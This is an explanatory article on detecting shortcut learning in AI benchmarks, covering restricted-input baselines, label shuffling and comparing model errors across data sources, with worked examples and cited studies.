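# Detecting shortcut learning in AI benchmarks by comparing errors across data sources

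## How a benchmark comes to reward surface cues

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine learning model to solve a dataset through an incidental regularity, such as a turn of phrase or the length of an answer, instead of the ability the dataset's builders wanted to test. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as one or more datasets joined to one or more metrics, with a way of combining the results. Shortcuts are a particular problem for benchmarks because researchers take the score as a measure of what a model can do. They are mistaken if the model earned its score through a shortcut, and the score alone does not show this. One way to find out is to group the test items by source and check whether the model's errors differ between groups.

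### A benchmark made from two sources

Suppose a team wants to test whether language models can mark school chemistry answers. It collects 1,000 written answers, half correct and half faulty, and asks a model to sort them. Two hundred come from a publisher's workbook. Another language model wrote the other 800, and the team prompted it to include a mistake in 400 of them. As a side effect of that prompt, the phrase "it is important to note" appears in 360 of these 400 faulty answers but in only 40 of the 400 correct ones from the same model. It never appears in the workbook answers.

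Now take a program with no chemistry in it, which marks an answer faulty if the phrase occurs and correct otherwise.

| Source | Answers | Accuracy | Faulty answers passed as correct | Correct answers marked faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook | 200 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| Model-written | 800 | 90% | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 1,000 | 82% | 140 | 40 |

The overall 82% looks respectable. On the workbook, though, the program passes everything, and it does no better than a coin.

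The 1,000 answers are the test set, the items used to score a model. Each has a label, the verdict counted as right. A baseline is a simple rule or model whose score is used for comparison. Marking every answer correct, for instance, scores 50%. The intended capability is the ability a high score is supposed to show, here marking chemistry answers. The phrase is a surface cue, meaning a feature of an item that helps predict its label and that a program can detect without the intended capability. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well by using a surface cue instead of that capability. A source is where a group of items comes from, which may be a dataset, a publisher, an annotator (a person who writes or labels items), a generating model or a construction procedure.

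### Why a random split does not help

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to train on one part of the data and test on another. If the team has 5,000 such answers in the same proportions and draws 1,000 at random for the test set, 4,000 remain for training. In both sets, the phrase then occurs in about 40% of the answers, and about nine in ten of the answers that contain it are faulty. A model that learns in training to associate the phrase with faulty answers will therefore benefit from it just as much in the test.

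Random drawing gives training and test items the same joint distribution of inputs x and labels y. The expected accuracy of a fixed rule f is Pr[f(x) = y], which depends only on the rule and that distribution. If a rule based on chemistry and a rule based on the phrase do equally well on the training items, they can be expected to do equally well on the test items. A random split can detect overfitting, where a model has memorised its training items and fails on new ones, but not a pattern that runs through the whole pool. A larger test set only measures the 82% more precisely.

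Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy dataset of stars and moons to show how a benchmark can reward a surface cue. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could therefore tell them apart by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. Using any of the three would pass a test on images drawn in the same way. The small network they trained had learned position, but this became clear only when they moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

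Many benchmarks for language models have no training set, but a model can still exploit surface cues in them by applying patterns it learned elsewhere, for example that the odd one out among several options tends to be the answer.

### How sources leave cues

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, divides misleading correlations into world-induced and sampling-induced ones. World-induced correlations exist in the world; for example, water birds appear more often in front of water. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the data were collected, as when only the photographs of water birds carry a photographer's signature. The difference matters for detection because a world-induced cue will probably appear in every source, while a sampling-induced cue may appear only in the source where it arose.

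A benchmark can come to reward surface cues most simply when its sources differ in their class priors, the shares of items that carry a given label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. If source s supplies a share w of the items and a share p of those are positive, a rule that uses only the source can reach an accuracy equal to the sum, over all sources, of w × max(p, 1 − p). Two hospitals of equal size with pneumonia rates of 80% and 10% allow 85%. The sum reaches 100% when each source carries a single label. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined such a case, a fake-news corpus in which every genuine article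 came from one newswire.

Each annotator who writes items for a benchmark is also a data source. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets whose items were written by paid online workers. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 items, and one of them wrote 24%. When the researchers gave the language model BERT the writer's identifier along with each question, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. Accuracy rose by smaller amounts on the other two datasets. The identifier contains no information about science, so the gain must come from a link between writers' habits and the answers. BERT could also often recognise the writer from the text alone. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, it reached F1 scores (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances misses against false alarms) of 0.76 to 0.91. For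 the top five in MNLI, a much larger dataset with 380 writers, the scores stayed below 0.5.

A writer's personal style can become a cue to the label if the writer phrases correct and incorrect items differently, or uses some labels more than others. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) documents the second habit among four annotators who labelled and explained the same pairs of sentences. One chose "neutral" most often and another "contradiction", and their explanations differed in length and in their use of negation and quotation. A model that can recognise the writer by style therefore has some information about the label.

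Machine-written wrong answers leave a similar cue. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, has four options per question. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten, with the additional wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to choose among the options without the question. It was right on 39% of MMLU, where chance is 25%, and on 41% of MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. If a classifier could spot all six machine-written options, it would have four left to choose from, as in MMLU, and could expect roughly the MMLU result. The similar scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since MMLU-Pro also contains questions that MMLU does not. The added options are likely to be recognizable partly because some are implausible. In *BenchMarker*,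 Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used a toolkit that flagged implausible wrong answers in 17% of MMLU-Pro items against 7% in MMLU. The flags come from language-model judges that agree only moderately with human raters on writing errors, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact figures.

A script that inserts errors can also leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found logs of an AI agent in which the written reasoning stopped at the step where the script had inserted the error.

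Formatting is perhaps the most familiar surface cue. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, layout, verbosity and confident wording among the features that mislead reward models, which score other models' responses, often to train them. In multiple-choice tests, the position of the correct option can also be a surface cue, but only if correct answers are unevenly distributed across positions. A model may still prefer option A in a balanced test, but that is a defect of the model that the benchmark does not reward.

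### Faults that resemble shortcuts

Several other defects distort scores and need different fixes. Verma found that, under a naive random split, 19.4% of the test articles in the fake-news corpus also appeared word for word in the training set. A model can classify those articles correctly from memory. Deleting the duplicates prevents this, but it doesn't remove surface cues, which work equally well on articles outside the training set.

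Contamination is a related problem, in which a language model has seen test items in its training text. Developers rarely disclose that text in full, so Balepur and colleagues searched the web for the items. On MMLU, the ten models they tested averaged 85% on items found online and 75% on the rest. Some of that gap may arise because the items found online are easier, but memorization seems the most likely cause.

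Wrong labels can also have the opposite effect and penalise a model for being right. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces such errors in benchmarks where a model has to apply a written policy to a case. Fixing one fault can also introduce another. The machine-written options made MMLU-Pro harder, but in 22% of its items the toolkit of Balepur and colleagues flagged options that were marked wrong but were in fact correct, compared with 10% of items in MMLU. All of these faults may be more common in one source than in another. A difference in errors between sources is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut while ruling out duplicates, contamination and bad labels.

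### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century that appeared to read, count and calculate, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In a 1907 study, *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. With number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 8% when nobody did. In tests with large blinders, he answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the tapping reached the right number.

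Pfungst divided the trials by whether Hans could see the questioner, which should make no difference to a horse that could count. An earlier, smaller pair of blinders had worked less well. In 39 of 108 trials with them, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and the horse was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted these trials as "not seen", as the owner did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual signs. Sorting test items carelessly by source can hide a cue in the same way.

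The standard account of shortcut learning in machine learning comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who describe decision rules as nested sets. Some possible rules fit the training data, and some of those also succeed on test data from the same distribution. Among the rules that pass both stages, only the intended solution keeps working on data that differ systematically. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the ordinary test but fail on the different data. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result equally well.

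This definition depends on having suitably different data to test on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead defines shortcuts in terms of the task. Certain features are relevant to solving the task as intended, and a correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious. A shortcut arises when a model relies on a spurious correlation. Under this task-based definition, a rule can be a shortcut even if no available dataset exposes it. The survey also notes that "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounder" are often names for the same problem, which makes the literature hard to search.

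Comparing errors by origin has no settled name either. Some papers call it a per-source breakdown. Others call it disaggregated evaluation, a broader term for reporting results separately for parts of a test set, and Xu and Gao report accuracy "by failure source". Split-source error analysis means dividing the test items by source and comparing which errors each model or baseline makes on each source. The kind of error matters as well as the number. In the chemistry example, all the workbook errors were faulty answers that the program had marked as correct, as expected of a rule that rejects an answer only if it contains a phrase that never appears in the workbook items.

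### Four questions to keep apart

People who argue about shortcuts tend to conflate four questions: whether a cue is present, whether the model uses it, whether it holds in other data sources, and whether using it is wrong.

Researchers can determine whether a benchmark contains a cue by examining its data, without testing a language model. For the chemistry benchmark, counting how often the phrase appears is enough.

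Models can differ in whether they use a cue. A second model might reach the same 82% by doing chemistry moderately well instead. Xu and Gao point out that a simple predictor that finds the label from part of the input proves that a cue exists, but testing whether a model relies on the cue requires changing it and seeing whether the model's answers change. Chandak and colleagues give the same caveat about their own figures, since a model that could choose from the options alone may not do so when it also has the question.

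Comparing errors across sources can reveal a shortcut only if the cue is less reliable in some sources than in others. The program's accuracy fell to 50% on the workbook because the phrase was missing there. If the phrase had appeared in the workbook's faulty and correct answers at the same rates as in the model-written ones, the program would have scored 90% on both sets, and the comparison would not have revealed the shortcut.

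The last question cannot be answered from scores, because the answer depends on what the benchmark is for. The water behind a bird is legitimate evidence if the task is to classify birds by habitat, but a distraction if the task is to recognise water birds by their anatomy. The question is subtler for multiple-choice tests. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that a high score from the options alone does not prove a dataset flawed, since a model may reach it by legitimate reasoning. Balepur and colleagues tried to measure how often that happens by having three strong models answer from the options and then guess the missing question. They counted a shortcut only where the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The lower figure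 may be too low, because the same researchers detected 47% of TruthfulQA online, and a model that had seen those items in training could have remembered the question instead of working it out.

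## Finding cues that predict the label

A benchmark's builders can look for surface cues before they test any language model. They hide enough of each item that the intended capability cannot be used, then check whether a program can still predict the labels from what is left. Such a program is a restricted-input predictor, which most papers call a partial-input baseline.

### Building a restricted-input predictor

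The part of the input to hide from the predictor depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to test whether a model can compare two texts, the predictor gets only one of them. If it is meant to test vision, the predictor gets no image. Xu and Gao studied benchmarks in which a model is given the log of a failed AI agent and must identify the step that went wrong. They argue that finding the error requires checking a step against the others, so most of their predictors score each step without seeing the text of the others. Such a predictor gives each step a score s(x, t, T), where x is the step's text, t is its position and T is the number of steps, and picks the step with the highest score.

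*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined rules that choose which step to blame for a failure using only the step's position, on 14 datasets from five benchmarks. Blaming the last step was almost always right in datasets where few failed runs had a single step that caused the failure. When a run has no such step, the label by convention tends to fall on the point where the agent gave up. In τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, replaying the run confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. On that 11.1%, position rules could do little better than chance.

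The next step is to train the predictor, or choose it from a list of candidate rules, on items other than those used to score it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual method, which is to remove the same part of every training and test item, train a model from scratch on the reduced training items, and score it on the reduced test items. If a benchmark has no training set, researchers can use cross-validation, dividing the test items into, say, five parts, training on four, scoring the fifth, and rotating until every item has a score. Items that belong together, such as several logs of the same task, should stay in the same part.

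Even simple rules need this separation. If someone tries 50 unrelated, worthless rules on 100 items with two equally common labels, each rule's expected score is 50%, but the best will typically reach about 61% by luck.

Let r(x) be the part of item x that the predictor h can see, and y the correct label. The predictor's accuracy on n items is

A(h, r) = (number of items for which h(r(x)) = y) / n.

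The choice of r also limits the expected accuracy of any predictor that uses only r(x). The best guess for each value of r(x) is the most common label among the items with that value. In the chemistry benchmark, let r(x) indicate whether an answer contains the phrase "it is important to note". Of the 400 answers that contain it, 360 are faulty, and of the 600 that don't, 460 are correct. The maximum accuracy is therefore (360 + 460) / 1,000, or 82%, which the simple program already reaches.

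The baseline for a predictor that uses only the cue is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which can be much higher than an even split would give. Comparing the predictor's accuracy with that of language models then suggests how much of their scores the cue could explain. In the logs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, a predictor that read one step at a time found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. Without the agent's written reasoning, the predictor's accuracy fell to 21.2%, so most of the information was in that reasoning.

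The result of this comparison can depend on the metric. Aegis, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, tests whether a model can identify which agents in a group were at fault. On a metric that gives partial credit, a rule that marks every agent as at fault scored 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only an exactly correct set of agents counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

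A last check is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including any choice between rules. Shuffling breaks the link between items and labels, so any score above chance that remains comes from the procedure. Anyone who had picked the best of 50 rules on the test items would again get about 61%, and would know that the first 61% meant nothing. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, uses the standard formula for the p-value, the probability of doing this well by luck:

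p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles).

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied the check to classifiers of brain recordings, with 100 shuffles each. One classifier scored 0.793 with the real labels and 0.502 on average with shuffled ones. No shuffle matched the real score, so p was 1/101, or 0.0099, the lowest value that 100 shuffles can give. Another classifier, which distinguishes two forms of dementia, scored 0.670 with the real labels and averaged 0.517 with shuffled ones. The shuffled scores varied so much that p was 0.099 despite this gap, which is weak evidence of any link with the labels.

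If a predictor passes these checks, the visible part of the items contains a cue to the labels. The cue may be purely an accident of how the benchmark was built. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for catching agent failures, a rule that uses only the order of declarations in an agent's configuration achieved a perfect F1 score on one of six sources. The source of the cue in ALFAgent is less clear. The text of the faulty step may carry traces of the script that inserted the error, or it may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader would spot it without the other steps. Xu and Gao say that their tests cannot separate these two cases. Either way, a high score on ALFAgent is not evidence that a model compared steps.

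### Hypothesis-only baselines

The method became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, paid online workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption.

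Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although it had no premise to infer from, the classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

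Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets, and beat the commonest label on six. A selection of their results:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote them for a given label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
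| SPR | Templates applied to existing annotations | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A pronoun replaced by one of two nouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model improved most over always guessing the most common label on the two datasets where people wrote hypotheses on request. Automatically constructed datasets were not always free of cues that predict the label, however. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result of any model, which was 80.6%.

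Gururangan and colleagues traced many of the cues to the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, workers often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never". To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. Half of all SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral. Entailed hypotheses tended to use vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Both words were in the workers' instructions, in an example where two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors". Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the 67% accuracy must come from many small cues.

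Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into those the classifier got right ("Easy") and those it got wrong ("Hard"). The best of three full models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones (its residual accuracy). The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. That is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because pairs without a giveaway may also be harder for a person who reads both sentences.

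### Answering from the options alone

In multiple-choice tests, the usual way to restrict a predictor's input is to hide the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small predictor of this kind on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. A simpler version is to show an already trained language model only the options and ask it to guess the answer. Balepur and colleagues ran a version that disregards correct answers when the model could also guess the question, using up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. Their automatic judge of whether the guessed question matched the real one agreed with human raters in 82% of cases.

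| Benchmark | Items flagged for shortcuts | Accuracy on flagged items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 31% | 74% | 79% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 23% | 80% | 80% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 76% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 6% | 60% | 78% |

The accuracies are averages over ten language models that saw the complete items. If these models had gained much from the shortcuts, they would probably have done better on the flagged items than on the others. They did so on only one of the 12 benchmarks, the graduate-level SuperGPQA, where they scored 53% on flagged items and 47% on the others. Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models. The filter may be one reason the models rarely did better on flagged items. It does not flag items whose question is easy to guess from the options, and those items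 may be easy in general, which would make the flagged ones look hard by comparison.

Badly written items seem to have mattered more than surface cues. Average accuracy was 75% on items that broke at least two of 19 rules for writing exam questions, and 83% on the others. Removing the badly written items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number of items at random. A benchmark can therefore contain many surface cues even when another fault causes most of its distortion.

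A rule that needs no training can also score well on TruthfulQA. Alex Turner's post *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could in theory answer 79.6% of the multiple-choice version correctly with the question hidden. The tree combines two tricks. The first discards every answer that would make another answer true as well, since only one can be correct. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" cannot be right if "water can be turned into wine" is also on the list. The second picks the odd one out. The tree uses whichever trick leaves fewer options and guesses among those. When a language model applied the tricks, accuracy was about two thirds, compared with 22% for random guessing. The theoretical figure may be slightly too high because some of the 256 questions were mislabelled.

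TruthfulQA's creators explained the weakness in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. They had designed the benchmark for answers in a model's own words, and wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another to cover most responses. In their original multiple-choice test, a model rated each answer separately. Later users showed all the options at once, so a model could use a group of near-identical wrong answers to identify the right one.

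In response, the creators made a version with two options per question, which removes the odd-one-out cue. Other cues do not depend on the number of options. According to *judging by the cover*, a project page on the surface features of TruthfulQA, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, but only 6% of the false ones do. If whether the true answer opens with a negation were independent of whether the false one does, a rule that picks the answer opening with a negation, and guesses at random when both or neither do, would be right about 60% of the time.

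### Text-only predictors for visual benchmarks

A model that answers questions about images without seeing them may be using general knowledge, or it may have picked up regularities in the questions. To separate the two, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, gave a language model, Qwen2-7B, only the text of each question and its options. They scored the model before and after training it on four fifths of the test set, always on questions it had not been trained on. The first score reflects what the model already knew, and the gain from training reflects patterns in the test set.

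| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Many questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench came from templates, and some answers were much more common than others. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench had the answer "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects was closer, a book was the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions where it was an option, and a bookcase in none of 42. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, but training on the rest of the test set did not help Qwen2-7B, so GPT-4o probably relied on knowledge rather than cues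 in the benchmark.

Testing a model without training it first can miss such patterns altogether. Without the images, the untrained model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark whose builders had selected questions that require vision. Both scores are close to guessing. After training, they rose to 39.1 and 29.5.

The trained predictor has seen the correct answers to most of the test questions, which gives it an advantage over any model that hasn't. Its score therefore measures the data, not the models. But a model can learn the same patterns without seeing the test. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench, its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

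### Finding cues that nobody suspected

Above-chance accuracy on partial input does not reveal which cue is responsible, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. The easiest place to look is inside a simple predictor. A linear text classifier gives each word a weight for each label, and the words with the largest weights are candidates. Word counts can do the same job without a classifier. Poliak and colleagues calculated, for each word, the share of the sentences containing it that carry a given label. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

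PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

In the chemistry benchmark, the phrase and the label "faulty" occur together in 36% of the answers. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 40% × 50%, or 20%. The ratio is 1.8, so the PMI is log 1.8. A PMI of 0 would mean no association. Rare words can have a high PMI by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating it.

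Sometimes this works very well. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a combination of many small decision trees, on hand-made features of VSI-Bench. For questions about an object's size, the average size of that type of object had an importance of 0.968 out of 1. Dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size, so a model can estimate the size of one without looking at the video. In other cases the weights are hard to interpret. The ALFAgent classifier gave its largest weights to words like "already", "so" and "now". When Xu and Gao deleted more conspicuous phrases, such as "repetitive loop", accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%.

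A search limited to single words can also miss cues that span two words. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool that searches for patterns of one or two elements. Each element is a specific word or a part of speech, and paired elements are a fixed distance apart. For each pattern, the tool displays the coverage, which is the number of items that match, and the productivity, which is the share of those items that carry the pattern's usual label. The chemistry phrase would have a coverage of 400 and a productivity of 90%. The tool groups specific patterns under general ones and lets the user read the matching items.

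The tool came out of work on SpaCE2021, a Chinese benchmark of spatial reasoning. The benchmark's builders took sentences from novels and essays, swapped words such as "inside" and "outside", and asked people whether the result still made sense. Simple models then reached human-level scores, which seemed implausible for such a task. Before the tool existed, the builders looked for cues by reading difficult items that models got right, noting suspicious nouns, and counting how often each noun appeared under each label. This method depended heavily on intuition.

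Deleting the items that match a pattern may create a new cue, so ShortcutLens can also estimate the effects of deletion. If the chemistry team removed all 400 answers containing the phrase, 460 of the remaining 600 would be correct, and a program that approved everything would score 77%. Gururangan and colleagues similarly warned that removing the contradictions that contain "no" from SNLI would make the word a sign of the other two labels. They suggested balancing cues across labels instead of deleting items.

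All these methods need someone to decide in advance what kind of pattern to count. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to propose the patterns. The system gives GPT-3 five texts from each of two groups and prompts it to complete a sentence about how the second group differs from the first. It repeats this with different samples until it has 60 descriptions, such as "is longer" or "is more positive". A second model then judges, for 400 random pairs of texts with one from each group, whether each description fits the text from the second group better. The system returns the five descriptions that separate the groups best.

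On 54 classification datasets, one of the five descriptions matched or came close to a human description of the positive class in 76% of cases. Many researchers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences, but the system found that it contrasts film reviews with plot summaries. A model could do well by recognising plot summaries, without learning what makes a sentence subjective. The dataset's creators built it that way in 2004, but Zhong and colleagues cite several later papers whose authors seemed unaware of this. The system also rediscovered the link between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI.

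The system's descriptions need checking. For six of the 54 datasets, none of its five descriptions was related to the human one. The system also cannot distinguish a surface cue from a difference the benchmark should measure, so people who know what the benchmark is for have to make that judgement.

### When the predictor finds nothing

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a model that sees only part of each item fails to predict the label. Feng and colleagues showed this with two constructed datasets. For one of them, they took SNLI, made three copies of each item, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. Every hypothesis then appears once with each label, so a hypothesis-only model cannot get more than a third of the items right, while a model that sees the whole item can read the label from the premise.

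A premise-only model would notice that trick at once. In the other dataset, therefore, they hid the label in both sentences. They added one of three code words to the premise (A, C or E) and one of another three to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination gives the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
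| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it. A model could score 100% by learning the nine combinations, without understanding either sentence, and neither the premise-only nor the hypothesis-only test would detect the code.

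Nobody builds a benchmark like this on purpose, so Feng and colleagues also looked for milder cases in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model, based on BERT, was right on 70.1% of items. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the items that had counted as hard because the hypothesis-only model got them wrong. For example, the model learned that "camera" in the premise and crying in the hypothesis go with contradiction, because people in photo captions usually smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues regard this as a surface cue, since a single noun looks useless to a human reader. Some of the gain may reflect legitimate inference, since "train" in the premise does make it slightly more likely that a boy is playing with toys.

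A score near chance therefore rules out only the cues that this predictor could have learned from this part of the input. Researchers can widen the search by showing the predictor fragments of several parts, as with the extra noun, but they cannot try every combination. Using such predictors to build a benchmark does not solve the problem either. SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning, uses wrong answers that were selected because they fooled a set of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, which saw the full items, soon solved it easily. Researchers cannot tell from the simple classifiers' failure whether BERT was better at everyday reasoning or found cues that those classifiers had missed.

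## Comparing a model's errors from source to source

After a restricted-input predictor finds a surface cue, a language model's errors give some evidence of whether the model uses that cue. A model that relies on the cue should do worse in sources where the cue often points to the wrong label, and most of its errors should be on items where the cue is wrong. Both patterns can have other causes, and most of the effort goes into ruling those out.

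### Tagging, scoring and resampling

The comparison starts by tagging every item with its source and the process that produced its label. The relevant part of CatchBench, which has both tags, tests whether a method can identify the capabilities that an AI agent has received but does not need for its task. Its 1,187 agent configurations come from six sources, and Zhao and colleagues obtained the labels in four ways. For three sources, two language models judged every capability, and a capability counts as excess only if both found it unneeded. In the fourth, the user's tool counts as needed and an attacker's tools count as excess. In the fifth, a capability counts as excess if the agent did not use it in one recorded run, which is only a rough proxy. In the sixth, the researchers added the excess capabilities themselves.

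The labelling process should have its own tag because it can favour particular models. Zhao and colleagues scored the two labelling models on the three sources those models had labelled, and got F1 scores of 0.824 and 0.955. A third model, which had no part in the labelling, scored 0.703. Some of that difference arises because a capability counts as excess only if both labelling models flagged it, so neither can miss one.

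The next step is to score each model and each restricted-input predictor separately on every source, alongside a trivial baseline for that source. Without the baseline, differences in class priors make the scores hard to interpret. In CatchBench, a rule that flags every capability as excess has an F1 of 0.763 on the source where 62% of capabilities are excess, and 0.154 on the source where 8% are. An F1 of 0.5 would therefore be below the baseline on the first source but well above it on the second.

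Accuracy alone also doesn't show which items a model gets wrong. Evaluators therefore count, for each source, the items that the model and the predictor both get right, that only one gets right, and that both get wrong. Recording the wrong answers helps too, because a shared cue is a more likely explanation when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer as the predictor than when the two merely fail on the same items.

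The last step is to estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance. Test items often come in groups that share a task or a text. For example, CatchBench includes 660 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service test, but they come from four agent models attempting the same 165 tasks. A confidence interval that treated the runs as independent would be too narrow. The usual remedy is a bootstrap over groups, which draws whole groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, then recalculates the difference. Xu and Gao do this 10,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of results.

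They score both methods on the same draw, since an easy draw helps both. For the same reason, separate intervals for two models are a poor guide to the difference between them. The intervals can overlap even when one model is reliably better on the same items. But no interval makes up for a source dominated by a few large items. One server in CatchBench declares 622 capabilities, and the best method in its source beat the trivial baseline by 0.008 or by 0.104, depending on how the researchers treated that server.

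### Why a gap between sources is not enough

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what a difference in accuracy can and can't reveal. Suppose a language model follows a cue on a share r of the items, and on the rest it works out the answer with accuracy q. In a given source, the cue is right with probability p. The language model's accuracy there is

A = r·p + (1 − r)·q.

If q is the same in two sources, it drops out of the difference:

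A₁ − A₂ = r·(p₁ − p₂).

Let r = 0.6 and q = 0.8, and let the cue be right on p₁ = 90% of the items in source 1 but only p₂ = 50% in source 2. The accuracies are 0.54 + 0.32 = 86% and 0.30 + 0.32 = 62%. The 24-point gap equals r(p₁ − p₂) = 0.6 × 0.4, so if p₁ and p₂ are known from a restricted-input predictor, dividing the gap by the 40-point difference between them recovers r. If the cue were equally reliable in both sources, there would be no gap.

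Now suppose a language model ignores the cue entirely (r = 0) and the second source is harder. If the model works out 86% of the answers in source 1 and 62% in source 2, it has the same accuracies as the model that follows the cue, so we cannot distinguish the two models by the gap alone.

One way to allow for difficulty is to compare a model's gap with the gap in other models. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions inside larger AI systems, looks for effects of training data this way. Kev 27B, one of the models it tests, averaged 47.7 points on nine tasks from sources named in the model's documentation and 61.0 on 26 other tasks, a gap of 13.3 points. Four control models had a gap of 18.7 points in the same direction, which suggests that the nine tasks are harder, rather than that training on their sources hurt Kev 27B. Subtracting the controls' gap leaves Kev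 27B with an advantage of 5.4 points on the named sources, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 11.0.

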